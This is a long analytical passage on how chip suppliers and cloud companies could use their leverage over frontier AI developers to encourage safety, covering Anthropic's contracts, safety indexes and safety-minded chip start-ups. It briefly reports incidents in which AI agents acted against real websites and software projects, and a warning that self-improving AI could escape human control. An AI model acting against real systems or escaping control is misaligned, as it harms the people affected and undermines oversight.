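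Suppliers learn from the developers too. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the report, one cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could learn to refine models faster with a partner than by waiting for its own models to mature. The report also quotes a document that described the information from a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Chip designers have to guess years ahead what developers will want, so a leading developer's plans are valuable to them.

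Refusing to sell would give up all this, and Anthropic could still turn to Nvidia or to the other of the two.

### The size of the deals

Anthropic's amended filing of November 2, 2026, gives the minimum it must spend with each of the three big clouds. Sean (2026) worked out the yearly averages in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
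|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn |

These minimums come to 31% of Anthropic's $895 billion in total commitments. Google's figure leaves out further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Google's TPU partner, Broadcom. Some of these amounts may cover the same chips, so adding them together could overstate the total.

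Anthropic has agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five gigawatts of next-generation TPUs from Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Each deal is for roughly 16 times the capacity of Colossus 1. Part of Amazon's capacity was already running in October 2025, when Amazon announced that Project Rainier, the cluster it built for Anthropic, was using nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips.

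Other developers also use these chips. Apple reported in 2024 that it had trained its larger language model on 8,192 TPUs, and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, chose TPUs in 2025. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon therefore supplies and partly owns two developers whose models compete with each other and with Amazon's own Nova models.

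FTC staff noted in January 2025 that customers could only rent the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft designed. By August 2026, Anthropic planned to buy $36 billion of Google's chips, Cherney and Hu reported. The purchase would reduce Google's leverage, since Google couldn't switch off chips that Anthropic owned.

### Shares without votes

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion three months later, more than twice what Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March, on top of earlier investments. Google's total stake is harder to establish because its parent company, Alphabet, refers only to "a private company" in its filings.

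Neither Google's nor Amazon's stake in Anthropic carries ordinary votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its strategic partners mainly own Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In 2025, The New York Times found in court filings that Google also had no board seat and no right to send an observer. Amazon may own up to 12% of Anthropic and Google up to 14.99%, but each can waive its own cap, so Anthropic's protection against its suppliers comes more from their lack of votes than from the caps.

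A shareholder without votes can't insist on a safety test, and it can't block one either. Google and Amazon do have some influence through money they have promised but not yet paid. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes the conditions:

- Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for the compute capacity it takes.
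- Google will provide up to $20 billion on request until December 2030, if Anthropic meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute agreements with other companies.

Both sets of conditions reward growth. A supplier could use the same structure to reward safety, for instance by releasing each $5 billion after an outside evaluator has tested Anthropic's newest model. But the promised money matters less than it did in the spring. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $35 billion still on offer is about a sixth of that total.

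Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). On the full $42 billion, the difference would be about $1.7 billion a year. A penalty like this might enforce a safety duty better than a threat to cut off supply, because a developer is more likely to believe a threat that also earns the supplier money.

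### What the contracts require

Anthropic must pay the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can end any of the three cloud contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem. It can also cancel any part of Microsoft's capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

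Published accounts of these contracts don't mention a right for the supplier to end them early. If Google could stop supplying on short notice, Anthropic would probably have had to tell investors, as it did about SpaceX's 90-day exit. Google and Amazon therefore seem to have little lawful power to threaten to withdraw capacity they have already promised Anthropic. They have more power when Anthropic wants extra capacity, as it often does. Anthropic's minimum spending with Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between its filings of October 26 and November 2.

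Some of the partnerships FTC staff examined gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, and several limited the developer's dealings with other clouds. Anthropic's arrangements now look fairly loose. It still calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", but it has promised to spend more with Google.

The partnerships could also give suppliers sensitive information from developers, including their models, development methods, chip plans, and customers' usage and revenue. Some contracts let the companies place engineers inside each other's businesses. The staff combined and anonymised their findings, so it is unclear which rights Google and Amazon have over Anthropic. Such access would help a supplier check a developer's safety practices much better than Nvidia can with a list of customers, but it would also help the supplier build a competing model.

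The published terms include no safety conditions, such as requiring Anthropic to test a model, delay a release or guard its weights in order to receive chips. FTC staff read non-public documents about all three partnerships, and the key terms they summarised don't include safety conditions either. However, the staff were looking for effects on competition, their information from the companies ended in September 2024, and Anthropic has since signed much larger contracts.

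A safety term could exist in the parts that remain private. Rijo's breakdown of the exhibits includes five financing agreements and a chip lease, but no cloud contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic also blacked out information such as chip prices, Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity milestones in the documents it did file. The rule it relied on lets a company withhold only confidential details that aren't material to investors.

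As with SpaceX's harm clause, the lack of any mention is good evidence that the supplier has no right to cut off supply on safety grounds. It is weaker evidence against a small duty, such as reporting serious incidents to the supplier, because investors might not need to know about it. A secret duty couldn't encourage other developers to become more careful, because they wouldn't know that being careful would help them get chips.

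### How buyers reduce a supplier's leverage

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and also uses AMD's GPUs. It manages these chips "as a single, fungible pool", according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Because Anthropic could cut its least valuable work first, losing a quarter of its compute should reduce the value it gets from compute by less than a quarter.

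Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the year starting October 2026. If it paid each cloud provider's minimum in equal yearly amounts, about 24% of that sum would go to Google and about 16% to Amazon. The actual shares will differ because new capacity arrives in stages and Anthropic can spend more than the minimum.

Anthropic is also looking for more suppliers. In May 2026, it was in early talks to rent servers with Microsoft's Maia chips. AMD has invested $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to a two-gigawatt deployment, according to TNW's *Anthropic planned a $7bn takeover of chip startup MatX, then walked away*. Anthropic is also setting up its own chip design team and has hired Amir Salek, who worked on Google's chips, and Clive Chan, who worked on OpenAI's. It has talked to Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip.

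Anthropic discussed buying MatX for about $7 billion, which would have been the quickest way to get a design team. MatX, a start-up founded by former Google TPU engineers, is designing a chip for training large models. For reasons Reuters couldn't discover, the purchase talks ended and became talks about a partnership. MatX then sought new investment at a valuation of about $4 billion, so the price discussed with Anthropic was roughly 75% higher.

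If Anthropic had bought MatX, it could have kept all the chips for itself. Under a partnership, MatX would stay independent and could sell to other developers and choose among them. A purchase would have given Anthropic more protection from its suppliers, but every other developer might have lost a possible alternative supplier.

OpenAI already has its own chip, Jalapeno. At a conference in August 2026, OpenAI said the chip outperformed a similar Nvidia processor and used less energy per unit of inference. A developer with its own inference chip could serve its users without a supplier's hardware, but would still need other chips for training. An inference chip therefore does more to protect OpenAI's current sales than to protect the development of its next model.

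### What still makes switching hard

Software is the most familiar obstacle to switching chips. Nvidia's CUDA, the platform most AI programmers learned on, works only with Nvidia's chips, and Trainium and TPUs each need their own tools. To move a model, engineers may have to rewrite the code that splits a calculation across chips, check that the results still match, and tune the code until it runs fast enough to justify the cost of renting the chips. FTC staff found that moving between AI chips or specialised cloud services could take a long time.

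Anthropic has already done much of this work by supporting several kinds of chip. A developer that has used only one kind would have to do it when switching, while its models were out of date or its users were waiting. Its supplier therefore has more leverage over it than the price of other chips suggests.

Contracts with minimum payments make switching suppliers more expensive, but only if the developer chooses to leave. If Anthropic moved all its work from Amazon to Google, it would have to pay Google for the new capacity and still owe Amazon the minimum. If Amazon wrongly withheld the capacity, Anthropic could try to end the contract and stop paying. The minimum therefore discourages Anthropic from switching to a cheaper supplier, but it doesn't strengthen Amazon's hand if Amazon threatens to cut off supply.

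Another obstacle is that TSMC also makes Microsoft's Maia 200, so moving to Maia would free Anthropic from Google but not from TSMC. Samsung would be a more independent choice because it makes both chips and memory. But it is a far smaller foundry than TSMC, and its most advanced factories have long produced a lower share of working chips per wafer.

A custom chip takes a year or more to become usable hardware, according to Cherney and Hu, and often much longer to become commercially important. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $370 million and announced the first Trainium five years later. MatX started in 2023 and plans to ship in volume from 2027. Microsoft introduced its second Maia chip more than two years after its first. A developer that starts designing a chip today will probably depend on other companies' chips for at least its next few models.

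These efforts could eventually make developers much less dependent on the companies that now sell them chips. A safety condition imposed by Google or Nvidia would then have little effect, and foundries and memory makers, which know the least about how developers behave, would hold the remaining leverage.

### Would a supplier use safety to hold back a rival?

FTC staff said cloud companies might limit compute for other developers, including their own partners. Commissioner Ferguson objected that the study was too quick and narrow to support broad conclusions (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The staff report didn't mention safety as an excuse for refusing customers, but it would be a useful one for a supplier that wanted to avoid the competition-law trouble of openly refusing a rival.

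Suppose that a supplier delays a customer's chips and the customer loses V dollars of value. The supplier owns a share s of the customer. Its own models pick up a fraction r of the customer's loss, and it also loses π dollars of profit on the chips. The delay benefits the supplier if

r × V > s × V + π

Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay costs the customer $20 billion (V), the supplier owns 15% of the customer (s, close to Google's cap), and the supplier would have made a $5 billion profit on the chips (π). The supplier loses $3 billion on its shares and $5 billion on the chips, so the delay is profitable only if its own models capture more than 40% of what the customer lost. In a shortage, the supplier can sell the same chips to somebody else, so π falls to nearly zero and the threshold falls to just over 15%.

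Google could plausibly reach 15%. Gemini is one of a few models that a dissatisfied Claude customer would consider, so Google may be tempted to hold Anthropic back during a chip shortage even though it owns shares in Anthropic. Amazon would probably lose by holding Anthropic back, because its Anthropic stake is very large and Nova is a much weaker competitor to Claude. That could change if OpenAI, which Amazon also part-owns, picked up most of the customers Anthropic lost.

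The formula leaves out the risk of losing other customers, which would worry both Google and Amazon. If either supplier cut off a rival on doubtful grounds, Apple, OpenAI and other customers would notice, and some would move to Nvidia. This risk is highest while Google and Amazon are still trying to persuade developers to rely on their chips.

So far, Google and Amazon have behaved more like suppliers that want Anthropic to grow than like rivals. Both have signed larger contracts with it and promised more money if it expands. Neither is publicly known to have withheld chips from Anthropic on safety grounds, whether sincerely or as a pretext. But a supplier wouldn't need to announce a refusal. Google could give the newest TPUs to its Gemini team first, and outsiders would have trouble telling that from an ordinary shortage.

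As with Nvidia and its Nemotron models, a safety rule would be more credible if it also covered the supplier's own models. If Google required a two-month test of Claude but not of Gemini, the rule would give Google a two-month advantage, whatever Google's motive. Google and Amazon have both published frameworks for assessing dangerous abilities in their own frontier models, Google in 2024 and Amazon in 2025. Either company could ask its chip customers to meet a similar standard and let an outside evaluator judge both the customers' models and its own. There is no public sign that either has done so.

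### Whether either motive favours safety

A supplier trying to hold back a rival could slow a dangerous model by accident. But it would choose its targets by how many customers they take from it. It would leave a careless developer alone if that developer sold little, and it might burden a careful one that was gaining customers. The supplier's own models would also pick up some of the business its rival lost, so the world would get much the same AI from a different company.

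A supplier that owns shares in its customer has a better reason to want that customer to be careful. An accident that destroyed Anthropic could cost Amazon its whole $238.7 billion holding. Suppose a two-month safety delay cut Anthropic's sales by a tenth during those months. At the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would lose about $1.1 billion in sales. If all of that came out of profit, a 12% owner would bear about $0.14 billion of the loss. The delay would be worth it to Amazon if it lowered the chance of such an accident by just 0.06 percentage points.

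However, investors might take the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind. If that lowered the value of Amazon's holding by only 1%, Amazon would lose $2.4 billion, and the delay would have to lower the chance of ruin by one percentage point to be worthwhile. A shareholder's view of safety testing therefore depends heavily on how much delay lowers the share price. A shareholder also has no financial reason to care about harm to the public that doesn't reduce the value of its shares, or about losses greater than that value.

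An investor with stakes in two competing developers has another reason to favour restraint. Amazon and Microsoft both own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they gain less than other shareholders when one developer overtakes the other. They might welcome an agreement between the two developers to spend longer on testing. But Amazon and Microsoft also rent out compute, and a race between developers raises demand for it. They have contracts for the next few years that pay them to supply more compute, but the public record shows no contracts that pay them for more careful testing.

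## A chip start-up that promises to favour careful developers

A founder could start a chip company to make AI safer, whereas Nvidia, Google and Amazon became chip suppliers for commercial reasons. The argument is that frontier developers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, so somebody will design better chips for them whether or not people who worry about AI take part. Whoever designs those chips first decides who receives the early batches. On this view, a safety-minded founder should try to be first and sell to the developers that test and guard their models best. Those developers would gain a lead over careless ones and could use some of it to do more testing.

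Success could bring other benefits. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a forum post about safety-motivated companies in general, argues that start-ups can attract investors who wouldn't donate to a non-profit. Those that succeed will later have money to invest and have trained skilled employees who care about safety.

Critics reply that faster, cheaper chips speed up AI for everyone, including careless developers. In forum debates about safety-motivated companies, some people argue that most start-ups do good, but not those that accelerate the most general kinds of AI. On that view, a better chip for frontier developers is close to the worst thing a safety-minded founder could make.

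### Would someone else build the chip anyway?

The founder wants to control who gets the best chip without speeding up AI, but this is hard. If a rival would have released an equally good chip a month later, the founder has barely sped up AI but controls the best chip for only a month. If the rival would have needed three more years, the founder keeps control for that long but has also made a chip that good available three years sooner.

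MatX, the start-up that Anthropic considered buying, describes its aim in *Our mission* as "bringing the world years ahead in AI quality and availability". It doesn't claim that similar chips would have arrived without it. MatX also trains small models from scratch to find out which chip designs suit them, so it does capability research in both hardware and software.

A founder's control over who gets a technology can end early if a larger company adopts it. Groq's chips kept a model's weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself, which let models answer more quickly. Nvidia now sells a Groq accelerator as part of its newest platform, according to *MatX*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. If Groq had reserved its chips for careful developers, the policy would have stopped mattering once Nvidia offered the same technology to everyone.

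MatX's chief executive, Reiner Pope, told Sekar and Lyons in *Reiner Pope (MatX)* that the company publishes all its research on attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. MatX does this to encourage developers to design models that will suit future chips. It keeps its work on number formats secret and will probably publish it a year or two after releasing the chip. Careless developers can use the published research as easily as careful ones.

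The best-known forum debate about hardware concerned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In February 2023, OpenAI argued that developing advanced AI sooner might be safer because it would leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning spare chips on which a new algorithm could suddenly run at enormous scale. A year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. Critics said more chips would mean a larger overhang and faster progress. Defenders thought a steady build-up would make progress more gradual and let developers find problems as they went. The dispute was mostly about how many chips the world should have. A founder who favours careful developers still has to address that question, because the new chips add to the total.

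### How selling only to careful developers can reduce their share

A hypothetical example shows how displacement can defeat the founder's plan. Careful developers hold 40 of the world's 100 units of compute. A start-up adds 10 units and sells them all to careful developers, who then buy 8 fewer units from other suppliers. Other developers buy those 8 instead. Careful developers now hold 42 of 110 units, so their share has fallen from 40% to 38%.

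Careful developers need 44 units to maintain a 40% share of 110, so they need a net gain of at least 4 of the 10 new units. In general, the fraction of new units they gain must be at least as large as the share they started with. The more of the world's compute careful developers already hold, the harder it is for a start-up to raise their share.

The answer changes if foundries are already making all the chips they can. The start-up then uses wafers and memory that other designers would have turned into 10 units of compute, so the total stays at 100. If careful developers make the same purchases as before, they hold 42% of the total, and everyone else's compute drops from 60 units to 58. Because the total is fixed, any net addition to careful developers' compute raises their share.

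A real start-up would probably fall between these cases, because it hopes to get more computing out of the same silicon. Suppose it makes 15 units from materials that would otherwise have produced 10. Careful developers buy all 15 and, as before, cut their other purchases by 80% of that amount, or 12 units.

| | Careful developers | Others | Total | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start-up | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
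| Total grows by 10 | 42 | 68 | 110 | 38% |
| Foundry limits hold the total at 100 | 42 | 58 | 100 | 42% |
| Same materials, 50% more compute from them | 43 | 62 | 105 | 41% |

All these cases follow one rule. Let s be the careful developers' original share, b the compute that the start-up delivers, w the compute that other designers can no longer make, and k the fraction of b that careful developers keep as a net addition. Their share rises if

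k > s × (1 − w / b)

In the example, k is 20%. The minimum is 40% if the total grows by 10, zero if foundry limits keep the total at 100, and about 13% in the last case.

The effects on timing are small. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as in the earlier calculation for Chinese developers, careful developers lose a little over two weeks relative to the others when total compute grows, and gain about as much when it is fixed. Growth in total compute also speeds up the whole industry by almost three weeks. A start-up that supplied far more than a tenth of the world's compute would have larger effects in both directions.

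The fixed total is the more realistic assumption for the next year or so. Pope explained in Frontier Systems' *Reiner Pope of MatX* that MatX depends on TSMC and the three big memory makers, so it would compete with Nvidia and Google for supply. But the memory shortage may ease after 2027, and Sacra warns that a delay at any of several steps could push meaningful revenue for MatX past that year, so MatX may start shipping in volume just as the total begins to grow more freely.

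Other start-ups are designing chips that avoid the bottleneck. Sacra reports that d-Matrix makes an inference product with an older TSMC process and without high-bandwidth memory. This is a sensible way to get chips made during a shortage, but such a chip takes less manufacturing capacity and memory from other designers and so adds more to the total supply of compute. Careful buyers would therefore have to keep more of the new compute for their share to rise.

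Careful developers would probably keep most of their new chips during a shortage, since they have more users than they can serve. Anthropic would also save little by using the big clouds less, because it owes them minimum payments. The start-up's policy therefore works best while chips are scarce. But a developer short of electricity or buildings may have to give up other chips to make room for the new ones.

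### What chip start-ups say about their customers

MatX, Etched, Cerebras and Tenstorrent do not appear to have published any customer policy based on safety. On its mission page, MatX looks forward to a world where everyone has a staff of AI doctors, tutors and assistants, but doesn't say which developers should get its chips. Its *Jobs* page lists values such as careful reasoning and good engineering, but no customer policy. Pope told Frontier Systems that MatX focuses on frontier developers because they "drive most of the spend".

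Etched makes chips only for inference. *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company has reached a valuation of $10.3 billion and that the memory maker SK Hynix is among its investors. Sacra reports that Etched has signed more than $1 billion of contracts and installed its first rack at Jane Street, which is a trading firm and not a frontier developer. Jane Street was probably an attractive first customer because it could pay and wanted fast chips.

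Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, has won OpenAI and Amazon as customers. Oracle will offer its machines from 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027*). When Cerebras sells through a cloud company, that company chooses who uses the machines. Tenstorrent, listed alongside MatX and Etched in *The 10 Coolest Semiconductor Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Haranas, 2026), also licenses its designs to other chipmakers, which gives it even less say over who ends up with the chips.

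Any of these companies could have an unwritten preference for careful developers, but like a secret contract term, it wouldn't encourage anyone to become more careful.

### Five or six possible buyers

A start-up that wants to supply frontier developers has few customers to choose from. Sacra counts about five or six possible buyers for MatX, and some of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, have their own chips. MatX has ruled out most other customers by designing its hardware for large language models and large clusters.

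Selling an unproven chip is difficult even without a safety policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that six developers each have a one-in-four chance of placing an order and decide independently. The start-up then has an 18% chance of getting no orders at all. If it rules out three of the six as careless, that chance rises to 42%, and the founder would have to tell investors about the added risk.

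By then the start-up will have spent most of its money. MatX has raised about $605 million, according to Sacra, and Pope said that sending one chip design to production costs around $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup MatX raises $500M to speed up large language models* (2026) reported that the latest round would pay for finalising the design. Pope also said that Nvidia's chips sell for $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt of data centre capacity. Even at half the lower price, a one-gigawatt order would bring in more than 12 times what MatX has raised. Few founders could turn down an order that large, and most investors would stop them from doing so.

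MatX's investors might be more sympathetic to this promise than most. Situational Awareness, a firm founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-led the latest funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026). Aschenbrenner has written at length about the dangers of superintelligence and AI companies' poor security. But his firm invests other people's money, and the other lead investor was Jane Street. A start-up that needs more money also has to satisfy its next investors, who may care less about safety.

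Cerebras disclosed in 2024 that G42, an Emirati technology company, had provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. A company that depends so heavily on one customer can't credibly threaten to drop that customer for any reason.

A safety policy could put off careful buyers too. Pope estimated that a frontier developer needs 50 to 100 engineers to support each kind of chip it uses, and that these buyers plan three to five years ahead. They won't want to commit that many people to a supplier that might later decide they are careless. The start-up could reassure them by promising not to cut off existing customers, but it would then have leverage only over new orders.

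Even a successful start-up would have limited leverage, in the earlier model's sense, because its buyers would have alternatives. Pope argued that customers aren't tightly locked in to any chip, since they spend so much more on hardware than on programmers that supporting several kinds is worth the expense. That helps a new supplier win its first order, but it also means that a developer the start-up refused could carry on with the chips it already uses.

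### Devices that might bind the company

Pope said that telling customers "trust us" does little to persuade them, so MatX shows them details of its chip and software under confidentiality agreements, which they can check against their own workloads. A promise about future sales is harder to check, and the founder would need some way to attach a penalty to breaking it.

The easiest way for the start-up to commit to favouring careful developers is to publish a policy. Developers would know what they had to do, and journalists and employees could point out violations. The company could still change the policy whenever it liked. It might face legal trouble if it misled investors about what it was doing, but it could usually avoid that by announcing the change openly.

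A founder could also register the start-up as a public-benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. One comment on *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* distinguished this legal status from "B Corp" certification, a private organisation's voluntary label, which doesn't create the same duties. In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so neither the public nor a careful developer that loses its place in the queue can do so. Directors also have wide discretion in how they balance the two aims, and could argue that selling to everyone makes money for safety research.

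A company can also easily give up benefit corporation status. xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and dropped the status by May 2024, but this wasn't widely known until CNBC reported it more than a year later.

Special voting shares could protect a customer policy from investors. If the founder holds most of the votes, investors can't force a sale to a careless developer, but the founder can still change their mind. A stronger version would give an outside trust one share with a veto over changes to the policy and over any sale of the company. Without the veto on a sale, a buyer could end the policy by keeping all the chips. The trust would need its own money and access to the sales records, and investors would probably pay less for shares in a company subject to its vetoes.

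Anthropic's trust, which elects most of the company's directors, is the closest existing example. It has broad influence over the company but does not hold a veto limited to a single promise. A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argued that the trust and the board were weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

The fourth device is third-party certification. An outside body could certify which developers are careful, so that the start-up doesn't have to judge its own customers, or it could certify that the start-up follows its policy. Either would help, but the start-up could still dismiss the certifier when a large order is at stake. It could make dismissing the certifier expensive by giving certified developers a contractual right to its first chips. A developer that lost its place would then have a legal claim and a strong commercial reason to pursue it.

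### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company voluntarily promised to pause training and release if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. Its competitors didn't share that commitment, and Anthropic removed it on February 24, 2026, after 29 months.

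Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The capability levels had proved ambiguous, because tests in areas such as biology could no longer show that a model was safe but couldn't show that it was dangerous either. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor reported that an executive also said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

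The original promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, pointed out that it had an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they preferred an honest change to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

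Anthropic still lost some trust over the change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

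A chip start-up would face the same difficulties sooner. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quoted the new policy's promise to delay development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A start-up with a similar exception could sell to any developer that Nvidia already supplies, which is nearly all of them. Without one, it would lose orders to Nvidia and have little effect on the developers it refused.

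The start-up's promise would also have to last longer. MatX's founders left Google in late 2022, more than four years before the company plans to ship in volume. A founder who promised at the start to favour careful developers would have to stay committed all that time before the first large order tested the promise.

Anthropic kept the safeguards that it had defined in detail and could manage, but gave up a more open-ended commitment that might have been enormously demanding. A start-up might therefore do better to promise something small and exact than to promise never to supply a careless developer. For example, it could promise to reserve the first fifth of each year's output for developers that meet a published standard.

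### Who counts as careful

In May 2026, Elon Musk decided that Anthropic was good enough to be a tenant of his data centre. On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying that neither the company nor its competitors were acting responsibly (Fortune, 2026).

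Two of the signers run hardware companies. Guillaume Verdon founded Extropic, which is developing a new kind of AI chip, and George Hotz founded the tiny corp, which sells computers for AI. Both have argued for faster and more open AI development, so they probably object more to the concentration of power than to the speed of development. If each signer started a chip company and sold only to developers they trusted, the companies could have very different customers.

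Another signer, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose July 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade of any developer. Tegmark didn't set the grades, and they don't contradict the statement's claim that Anthropic isn't safe, because a developer can be unsafe and still score better than its rivals. A start-up would have to decide whether to sell to the best developers available or only to those that are good enough, and there might not be any.

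Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. The table shows which of them could buy chips from a start-up that used the overall grades as its standard.

| Minimum grade | Developers that qualify |
|---|---|
| B | None |
| C+ | Anthropic |
| C | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| D | The same three and Meta |
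| D- | Those four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. A C+ standard would leave the start-up with one customer, which could then name its price. It would also have been unstable, because OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition and dropped to a C in July. A start-up that had spent months adapting its software for OpenAI would have had to turn it away.

If the minimum grade were a C, the policy would hardly differ from ordinary business, because the three developers that qualify are also the largest. Epoch AI estimates that they used about 74% of the five leading developers' compute in December 2025. Under the displacement rule, if the start-up's chips all add to the five developers' total, these three would have to keep at least 74% of the new chips just to maintain their share.

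The grades are also too imprecise for a cut-off. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies publish, and says it is hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The reviewers chose their own weightings, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and OpenAI's 2.28 is larger than the reviewers' disagreements. The evidence ends on June 3, so it doesn't cover the summer's incidents in which AI agents acted against real websites and software projects.

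Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index's method penalises companies that release their models' weights, since customers can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Customers can also remove controls, so a chip seller might reasonably side with the index. But it would then be presenting its position in a dispute about open models as a safety standard.

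A founder could reward one practice that outsiders can check, such as giving independent testers access to every model before its release, rather than grade whole companies. Developers would know what they had to do to qualify, and a small one could do it as easily as a large one if somebody paid for the tests. Anthropic's critics would still object to selling the company chips, because they think it shouldn't be racing to build self-improving AI at all, and testing finished models doesn't address that objection.

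## Proposals to make safety a condition of buying chips

In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed that the American government require every buyer of Nvidia chips to sign up to "at least the voluntary commitments" that seven AI companies had made at the White House that July (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’*). Those companies had promised to test models rigorously before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and was running Inflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia had invested.

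The government never imposed the requirement, and Suleyman himself thought the odds of legislation were "very low". Nvidia declined to comment on the idea, and less than two weeks later it and seven other companies signed the commitments for their own models.

The commitments stayed voluntary, and the signatories kept them unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was a little over half of the available points. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area. Some of them may protect their weights better than they disclose, but a chip seller would also have had trouble finding out whether they did.

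Suleyman's condition would have required nothing new of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had already signed the existing commitments, and it had no penalty for a company that signed and then skipped the tests. He did say that the government should probably ask for more than those commitments. A rule that named only Nvidia would also work less well now that Google and Amazon supply chips to other developers.

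The government has since attached several conditions to chip sales, for other reasons. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule set reporting and security conditions, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Nvidia attacked it the day it came out, Fortune (2025) reported. When the government allowed sales of the H200 to China, it required an outside review of the chips and an adequate supply for American buyers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Capacity (2026) reported in March that Commerce Department officials had drafted a rule under which companies anywhere in the world would need American approval to buy AI accelerators. The rule that took effect in November was much narrower. All these measures concern where chips go and who uses them, and none requires a developer to test a model.

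### Customer checks by cloud companies

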